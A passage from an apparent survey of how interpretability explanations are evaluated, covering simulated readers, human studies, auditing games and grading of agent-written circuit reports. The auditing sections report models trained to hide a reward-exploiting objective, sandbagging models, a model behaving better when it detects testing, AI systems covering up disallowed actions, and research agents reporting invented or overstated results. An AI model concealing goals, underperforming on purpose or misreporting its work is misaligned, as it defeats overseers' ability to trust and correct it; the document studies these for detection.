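Another way to limit the reader's prior knowledge is to train a simple model to act as the reader. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method and called the tests SimEvals. Researchers train the reader on many examples, each with an input, an explanation and the correct answer, and then test it on new ones. They train a separate reader for each kind of explanation, and one with no explanation.

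Chen and colleagues compared these readers with people on two tasks, predicting a model's output and predicting whether that output would rise if one feature of the input increased. LIME and SHAP are attribution methods that give each feature a score. The trained readers in the table learned from 100 examples.

| Information given | Output: trained reader | Output: people | Effect of an increase: trained reader | Effect of an increase: people |
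|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 81.9% | 99.2% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | – | – | 57.3% | 41.4% |
| No explanation | 85.7% | 70.7% | 57.9% | 48.6% |

The trained readers' results correctly predicted that LIME was the explanation that would help people, although the trained readers used it far better than people did. But the ranking of explanations depends on the task. When trained readers had to detect whether someone had filled in missing data with averages, those given 100 data points at a time reached 99.8% with SHAP and 64.5% with LIME.

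A SimEval therefore measures whether an explanation contains the information needed for a task, but a person may fail to find that information. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn against treating small differences between trained readers as meaningful.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

People usually want explanations of much messier behaviour than answers to questions about patients and film reviews. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour by language models, mostly in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of the programming function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the familiar names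 had apparently misled the model.

The agent ran experiments like this on thousands of behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, where the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. A reader saw the conversation and judged whether the claim was true, with or without help from an explanation.

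Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. The explanations did not improve predictions by the five readers they tested, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on the agent's written findings, using about 22,000 examples for the smaller model and 34,000 for the larger. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident, specific details that were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so the explanations had less room to help them and more easily lowered their accuracy.

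A researcher who had used only a weak reader would have called the training a success. The positive results on medical and income data might also not hold for stronger readers, since Mayne and colleagues did not use the most capable models available. Karvonen and colleagues suggest instead that the results disagree because explaining a classification from a short list of features is easier than explaining unusual behaviour in an open conversation. Nobody has yet separated the two possibilities by testing the same readers on both kinds of task.

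The two studies also disagree about privileged self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge the claims directly, each on data about itself and on data about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both results could be right, because this test differs from swapping explanations and the advantage Mayne and colleagues found was small.

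### Interpretability tools as explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also gave readers three tools that describe activations in words: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders with labelled features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores below are for behaviour in Gemma 3 27B. Each is the probability that the reader rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

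| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any reader, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Calling the tools more often did not help, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts.

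The readers did use the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims after consulting the natural language autoencoder, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims.

The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. In one misleading case, a user asked about the goals video streamers set, without naming a streamer, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

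These tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide a secret or an unusual habit. In those tests, the descriptions often included a concept that appeared nowhere in the prompt, which was a strong clue. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something the reader can already see in the prompt, but the reader doesn't know how it leads to the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain this information, and that explaining the link may require access to circuits or weights.

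### What a test of circuit reports would need

Most of this evidence concerns models' own explanations, attributions and concepts. Simulation tests in which a reader receives a circuit report are hard to find. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) perhaps comes closest. It used the internal variables that drive a model's behaviour to predict whether the model's answers would be correct. On inputs unlike those used to build the predictor, these variables worked better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. This shows that knowing a mechanism can help predict behaviour, but the predictions came from the model's activations, not from a reader who had only a written account.

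A test of the IOI report would need prompts that GPT-2 small sometimes gets wrong. The model is almost always right on the standard sentences, so a reader could predict nearly all its answers without the report by always picking the right name. Sentences with an extra mention of Mary would be a better test. Always picking the right name would predict the model's answer on only 76.6% of them, and a good report should help the reader identify the ones the model gets wrong.

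The test should also include questions about interventions, because circuit reports make claims about them. For example, readers could predict how far the logit difference falls when researchers ablate all three name mover heads. A reader given a report that omits the backup heads would probably predict far too large a fall. General knowledge of grammar does not help with this question. The report must not contain the test results, or the reader could look them up.

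The test would also need a reader with no report and at least two comparison reports. One could have the same length and style as the original but assign the heads the wrong roles, to check whether the details matter. The other could describe the model's behaviour without mentioning its internal parts. If readers predicted the behaviour as well with this report as with the original, the description of the circuit would have added nothing to their predictions.

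Finally, language models may already know a famous circuit like this one from their training data. A fairer test would use circuits that no reader has seen. One possible starting point is the collection in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), which has 84 partly artificial circuits and notes on what 163 of their components do. They built it to test whether AI agents can write such explanations, but researchers could also give the notes to readers and see whether the readers' predictions improve. Even if they do, reports might not help with the messier circuits of ordinary language models.

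## Do explanations help people understand a model or find its faults?

Explanations are easy to test on AI readers, but people may get less out of them. The 28 people in Hong and Roth's study became more confident but barely improved, and people made much worse use of LIME than the AI readers that Chen, Johnson and colleagues had trained. Tests with people are also uncommon. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that researchers validated automatic measures of explanation quality on real users only about 20% of the time.

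### Three levels of evaluation

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe a classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim that sorts evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** gives explanations to experts who are doing a real task. For the email network, a bank's fraud investigators could use a report while deciding which messages to block.
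- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses a simpler task that stands in for the real one, so lay people can take part. They might predict which emails the network will flag.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers compute a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness under ablation.

Most researchers use the third level because it is quick and cheap. They have to assume that a better score means a more useful explanation, and they can check this only by testing the explanations with people.

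### Designing a test with people

Suppose researchers want to know whether a report on the email network helps people predict its verdicts. Each participant first sees 20 emails with the network's verdicts, then predicts the verdicts on 20 new ones. The test uses new emails because participants could answer the old ones from memory.

As in tests with AI readers, researchers also need a comparison group without the report. This group must be made up of different people, because those who have read the report can't simply forget it. The comparison can also show that a report does harm. Nofshin and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely so heavily on an AI's advice that they made worse decisions than they would have without an explanation.

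The test emails should include some that the network gets wrong. Otherwise people, like AI readers, could score well by judging each email for themselves. Image tasks are especially prone to this problem. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people often succeeded even though the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the picture, probably because they could recognise the object themselves.

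Researchers should measure readers' performance separately from their satisfaction, because someone who says "I understand how the network decides" may be describing how clearly the report is written.

### Which explanations have helped

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared explanation methods by testing people on counterfactual simulation. Prototypes, which explain a decision by pointing to a similar example, did better than LIME. Chen and colleagues later found that LIME worked best on the same kind of task. Nofshin and colleagues use this conflict to argue that researchers learn little from studies comparing named methods, because the results don't show why a method worked or whether it will work on another task.

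The researchers propose comparing properties of explanations instead. Someone who was denied a loan may want only the few factors that mattered most, while a compliance officer checking whether the AI used gender needs an accurate list of every factor, however small. They generated explanations with different properties, tried them on simulated users, and then tested the most promising ones on people.

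Faithful explanations helped users predict the AI's output and spot a forbidden factor. For counterfactual simulation, the important property was robustness, meaning that the explanation changes little when the input changes little. This makes sense, because a reader has to apply an explanation of one case to a slightly different one. The value of short explanations depended on how much detail a user could take in. The simulations had predicted all these results, although the simulated users resembled the best-performing people more than the rest.

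Other studies tested whether automatic scores predict which explanations will help. In the largest of those that Baer and colleagues discuss, Colin and colleagues (2022) showed 1,150 people an AI's answers alongside heatmaps highlighting the parts of each picture that influenced the AI. Participants then predicted its answers to new pictures. Across several image tasks, a heatmap method's correctness score had no clear link to how well people predicted the AI's answers. On some datasets, the methods with better scores helped people less.

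Those results don't prove that correctness is unimportant. The methods also differed in how complex and sparse their heatmaps were, and the more correct heatmaps may have been harder to read. The differences in correctness were also often small. Three experiments avoided this problem by deliberately giving people wrong explanations for tasks such as identifying birds or architectural styles, and people performed worse. But these experiments measured how well people and the AI did the task together, so the harm could have come from misplaced trust in the AI, even if people understood it just as well.

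### Setting correctness at exact levels

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment that varied only the correctness of the explanations. They invented an AI that sorts wavy lines into two classes, so they knew what a correct explanation would highlight. Each line was 200 points long and consisted of random ups and downs plus one added feature 30 points long. The line belonged to class A if the feature was a peak and class B if it was a valley. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the feature was hard to find by eye.

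A heatmap showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. A fully correct heatmap covered the whole feature. The researchers made it less correct by moving it sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, it covered 21 of the feature's 30 points and 9 points next to it. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same at every level of correctness.

The researchers assigned 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to one of four levels. Each person predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

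| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference because people at 70% were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

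The study was too small to settle that comparison. Baer and colleagues had planned for groups of 50, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points if scores had varied as little as they expected. Scores in the top two groups varied more. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.6 points would require about 125 people per group. Many comparisons between explanation methods probably involve differences this small, so a user study with a few dozen participants will often fail to show which method is better.

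The 69% average also combines very different results. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which someone guessing would manage less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps thus mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

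More than half of the people who saw a perfectly correct explanation therefore did not reliably understand a very simple rule. Part of the reason may be that the heatmap, like a claim about where a circuit is, shows where to look but not what the AI does there, so participants had to discover the difference between peaks and valleys for themselves. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six people in the fully correct group described only the highlighting. A written report that stated the rule might well have helped them, but the researchers did not test one.

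Good predictions did not always mean that participants had found the rule. Of the 23 people with high scores, 12 described it correctly, 9 described something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned which highlighted shapes go with which class without noticing that only the peak or valley matters.

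People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor measure of how well they could predict the AI. When the heatmaps were 70% and 55% correct, accuracy was close to guessing, but 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly hardly at all when they weren't. Surveys of user satisfaction are therefore least informative when explanations are faulty.

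Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether a 55% correct heatmap is worse than no heatmap. The invented AI also never made a mistake. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation accurately shows it.

### Auditing games

Someone can predict a model's behaviour accurately on ordinary inputs and still miss a fault that rarely shows up. Researchers test fault-finding with auditing games, in which a "red team" trains a model to have a hidden fault and a "blue team" tries to find it. Because the red team knows the fault, the researchers can check the blue team's answer. To measure how much a tool helps, they compare investigators who have it with investigators who don't.

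Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises. Their red team gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and trained the language model not to reveal this objective. The blue teams could use behavioural tests and interpretability tools, and all but one could also use the training data. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. The game showed that people can uncover a planted objective, but it gave little reason to credit the interpretability tools.

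*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one blue team examined ten models for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team and ten models are too few to estimate how often a method detects sandbagging, and the team could not repeat the game blind once it knew the answers. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders and probes only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so the promising results from those methods still need to be tested in another blind game. The paper also reports that automated auditing agents still had severe limitations and that people remained better at detection.

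AI agents have an advantage over people because researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in May 2026, when they had agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as in Marks and colleagues' game. The model's pretraining data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon, and noticing a bias such as the one for chocolate was not enough.

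Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

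This is better evidence for an interpretability tool than the 2025 game provided, but three choices helped the natural language autoencoder:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work on this kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone investigating an unknown flaw would have no such hint about where to look.
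- The autoencoder began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. This is legitimate, since an auditor could do the same with a real model, but the descriptions may partly reflect what the autoencoder remembered and not just what the activation contained.
- The researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a good reason, because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but the change favours the tools that produce it.

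Agents also did not find significantly more individual biases with the tool. It mainly helped them connect a strange behaviour to its cause.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers usually plant flaws by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and that results can vary a great deal with how the fine-tuning is done. In their tests on behaviour that nobody had planted, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve predictions. A tool's success in an auditing game is therefore weak evidence that it will explain an ordinary model's odd behaviour.

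Explanations have sometimes helped people find real faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This discovery is good evidence that the descriptions were useful. But nobody ran the same investigation without them, and searching the training data for English prompts with non-English responses might also have found the problem.

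Auditors also have to deal with false statements in the descriptions. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the autoencoder's description included a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens, and they trust general themes more than specific details. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading, so it may not hold for claims about what the model believes or intends, which auditors care about most.

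### Direct usefulness or full understanding

A partly false description can still help an auditor if it leads to the faulty data, but someone who wants to know how the model works would count it as a failure. Interpretability researchers disagree about which standard should guide the field.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measure their progress on "proxy tasks". These tasks have clear results and are chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

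Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. This only partly removed the awareness, so 8% may not be the true rate either. Still, the intervention exposed a problem that the tests had missed, without the researchers needing to know which circuit recognises a test.

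Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own study of sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations using few features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, their prediction that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data proved mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models also gave poor results. They now think they would have progressed much faster if they had used such tests from the start. They don't claim that more ambitious work is useless or should stop.

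Anthropic's team, long associated with the ambitious goal, has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so investigators need to find out quickly what led a model to act as it did.

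People who still aim for full understanding accept that practical methods can give quicker results. But they argue that two explanations of a model's behaviour, such as that it is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, may predict the same outputs on every test anyone has run. Knowing the mechanism could show which explanation is right. They also expect future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works have some chance of predicting when it will fail. And they think the field can measure its progress towards full understanding, because researchers are still far from passing the strictest tests of circuits.

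A further objection is that judging by usefulness selects the wrong methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, points out that interpretability tools then have to compete with simple methods that look only at a model's outputs, and the winners survive whether or not they add to anyone's understanding. The essay says natural language autoencoders fail on both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. Given the audit results, this is too harsh on their usefulness, but it is a fair complaint about what they explain. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

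The strongest argument against the ambitious side comes from research on circuits. No one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding would have to mean being able to answer any particular question about the model given enough time. But to be sure of an answer, a researcher must also check that no other part of the model changes it. This is hard even in GPT-2 small. In its indirect object identification circuit, backup heads take over when other heads are ablated, and negative heads lower the score of the right answer.

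Researchers disagree about how much detail there is to understand. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they had misjudged an early image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this also holds for language models, the ambitious goal is less remote than Google DeepMind's team believed, though researchers would still have to work out how a very large number of readable neurons act together.

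## How are whole reports graded, including those written by AI agents?

The tests described so far each check one thing, such as a circuit, a label or a reader's predictions. A finished report makes many claims, and some can be true while others are false. Experts need a long time to check them all, and AI systems can now write reports faster than experts can read them. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, describes a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about a model, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and starts another round if the results are weak.

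A grader can compare a report with a published expert account of the same model. This works for ordinary models, but the grade is only as reliable as the experts' account. Researchers can also build a model with a known mechanism and grade reports about the model against that mechanism. This gives them a reliable answer key, but such models are small and artificial. A third method is to rerun the report's code and check that its conclusions follow from the results. This needs no answer key, but a well-run experiment can still lead its author to a false conclusion.

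### Matching a published answer

Haklay and colleagues asked an AI agent to explain circuits that experts had already studied. The six tasks were IOI in two models, the greater-than task, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's parts, so it did not have to find the circuit itself.

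The agent studied one part at a time. It could see where an attention head attended and which words the head's output favoured, and it could patch the head's activation. After each round of results, it wrote several hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, often with new prompts. It averaged 4.5 rounds per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar descriptions.

The grader was GPT-5, used as an LLM judge (a language model that grades explanations). For each part, it read the agent's description and picked the closest match from the experts' descriptions of the groups in that circuit. The agent got the part right if the experts had put it in that group. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of full agreement with the experts. A simpler system did about as well by reading the results of a fixed set of experiments and writing its descriptions in one pass.

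This kind of matching is lenient. The greater-than circuit has only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time. Matching also ignores details that the experts never mentioned. In one run, the agent claimed that an IOI name mover head works for human names but not for companies. A judge could match this description to the name movers without anyone checking the claim about companies.

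### Doubtful labels and remembered answers

Some of the experts' own labels are doubtful. In Pythia-160M, the head labelled "previous-token" usually attended most to some other token. Haklay and colleagues found a larger problem in the box task, where experts had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. On 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time, and one of them attended most to it only 2% of the time. The label might still suit the group as a whole, but an agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for it.

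Comparing only the final answers also gives no credit for good research. The agent and the one-pass system had similar scores, even though the agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences and the one-pass system could not test anything.

Another problem is that the language model may have memorised the answer. When Claude was asked about the IOI circuit without access to tools, it listed every published name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate-token, previous-token and induction head, and wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. Memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing the heads, and most of its descriptions used different terms from those in the original paper.

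To find out whether the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before the systems saw them:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Suppose a head's attention is 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.1 each on "John" and "store", and shuffling moves the 0.8 to "store". With α at 0.7, the system is given 0.31 for "Mary" and 0.59 for "store". Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7. A system working purely from memory would have done equally well at any α, so both were using the evidence.

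They lost little accuracy at lower values, which could mean that memory was helping or that the real pattern was still visible. If each prompt has a different shuffle, "Mary" still averages 0.47 in this example, compared with 0.26 for each of the other words. The test also can't rule out a mixture, in which a system remembers the possible roles and uses the evidence to choose between them.

### Grading without the experts' descriptions

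Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it copies. They defined the distance between the two heads as the average change in the model's output probabilities.

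A good grouping puts each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a head's average distance from its own group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group. The table gives average scores for the five tasks tested.

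| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts, so the measure may help researchers choose between runs of an agent. But even the experts' groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21, which suggests that heads with the same published role are often not interchangeable. The measure also can't detect a wrong description, such as when an agent groups the name movers correctly but misstates what they do.

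Giving agents a task with a measurable outcome avoids the need to judge descriptions. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked newer agents to pick the one feature, out of 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2, that best represents a concept such as Portuguese text, and then measured the chosen feature directly. The best agents' features were nearly as good as the experts' at separating texts about the concept from similar texts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 compared with 98.9. They were much worse for steering, which means strengthening the feature to make the model produce the concept. The best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts.

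Some of that gap may come from the test itself. The agents could measure when a feature was active but could not try steering with it, and some of the experts' features came from public steering presets. But the agents also often misread the measurements they had.

### Mechanisms known by construction

Researchers can avoid both doubtful labels and remembered circuits by testing agents on models with built-in mechanisms. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, grades open-ended descriptions of black-box functions but does not focus on circuits. Khan and colleagues created AgenticInterpBench to test agents on circuits. It uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench, each trained to follow a known program, and leaves out the IOI models because agents may remember that circuit.

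One of these models reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues traced each of the 163 parts in the 84 circuits back to the program and gave it a written description and one of five role labels, such as "indicator" for the MLP layer and "aggregator" for the head.

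Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times per part. It then labels every part and describes the overall task. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
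| Quality of part descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role labels are the easiest thing to get right. An agent that called every part a "mapper", the most common role, would be right 44% of the time. Qwen chose the right label for two thirds of the parts but described them poorly, so grading only the labels would have missed most of its mistakes.

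The task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because HyVE sees examples of the model's inputs and outputs. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running both on the same Claude model. Both described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the model it was studying in only 15 cases. In four, it guessed the task from the examples without loading that model.

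### How far LLM judges can be trusted

Khan and colleagues had two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each description, and kept the lower score. To check the judges, two people graded 68 descriptions of parts without knowing which model had written them. The lower human score and the lower judge score agreed at 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two people agreed with each other at 0.83. For task descriptions, people and judges agreed at 0.80.

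Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did. Gemini gave its own descriptions 0.90, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.85. This didn't change the ranking of the four models, and taking the lower of the two scores limits how much one judge's bias can inflate a result.

People and LLM judges agreed less about whether an experiment would test a hypothesis. Agreement between the two people was only 0.37 on the same set of parts, so Khan and colleagues left this measure out of the official benchmark. These results support using LLM judges to compare a description with a known answer, but give much less support for using them to judge the quality of experiments.

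### Where the agents failed

The models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis. When a researcher checked 17 parts, each of the three stronger models had based its hypothesis fully on its observations for 16 of them. They had more trouble testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually worked, but its experiments were less likely to test the whole hypothesis.

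In the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one agent claimed that the attention head attends mostly to the "x" positions. It planned to ablate the head and see how the output changed. That test would show that the head matters, but not where it attends. In fact, the head attends equally to all earlier positions and averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues also used a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B. They worked out the roles of ten parts by hand and deliberately included some that look important but have little effect. Claude described eight parts correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had described the artificial circuits best, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook a suggestive signal for a cause. Ten parts are too few for a reliable ranking, but Gemini's result shows that success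 on models with built-in circuits does not guarantee success on ordinary ones.

### Checking a report against its own code and data

A report can also misrepresent the experiments behind it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, cites earlier work that found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator built to find such problems in interpretability research. The paper tests it on 30 research outputs: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate known results, ten explorations by agents of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten code repositories from human researchers.

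The evaluator follows a checklist with three parts:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the results? Did the researcher follow the plan, justify the main choices and report how uncertain the results are?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run and compute what it should? One agent repeats the study without seeing the report, and another checks whether the results match.
- **Generalisation.** Do the findings hold for at least one example on another model and one new input? If the researcher proposed a new method, does it work on a similar task?

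Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, but the problems were less serious than these rates suggest. Many of the reproducibility failures were crashes that the agent fixed in later code. The coherence failure rate equals the share of outputs that lacked error bars or significance tests for their main results, including all 20 by AI agents. Leaving these out is a real fault, but it does not make a conclusion false.

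Other failures were more serious. In a replication of the IOI study, the AI agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random parts. In a study of acronyms, the reported score was 0.66 but the repeat gave 0.72, because the original code used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was not disclosed. One of the human repositories lacked the code for two experiments.

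Three of the researchers graded the same outputs by hand, one person per output, and found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others. One of the 20 it missed was a score that the report presented as a neuron's overall effect, although it came from only one of the tasks. The researchers largely agreed with the evaluator's reasoning when they reviewed it, but they were grading their own system. With only one grader per output, the study also can't measure how often two experts would agree. *Beyond fabrication* found no study that had checked such verdicts claim by claim against labels from people who hadn't seen the verdicts.

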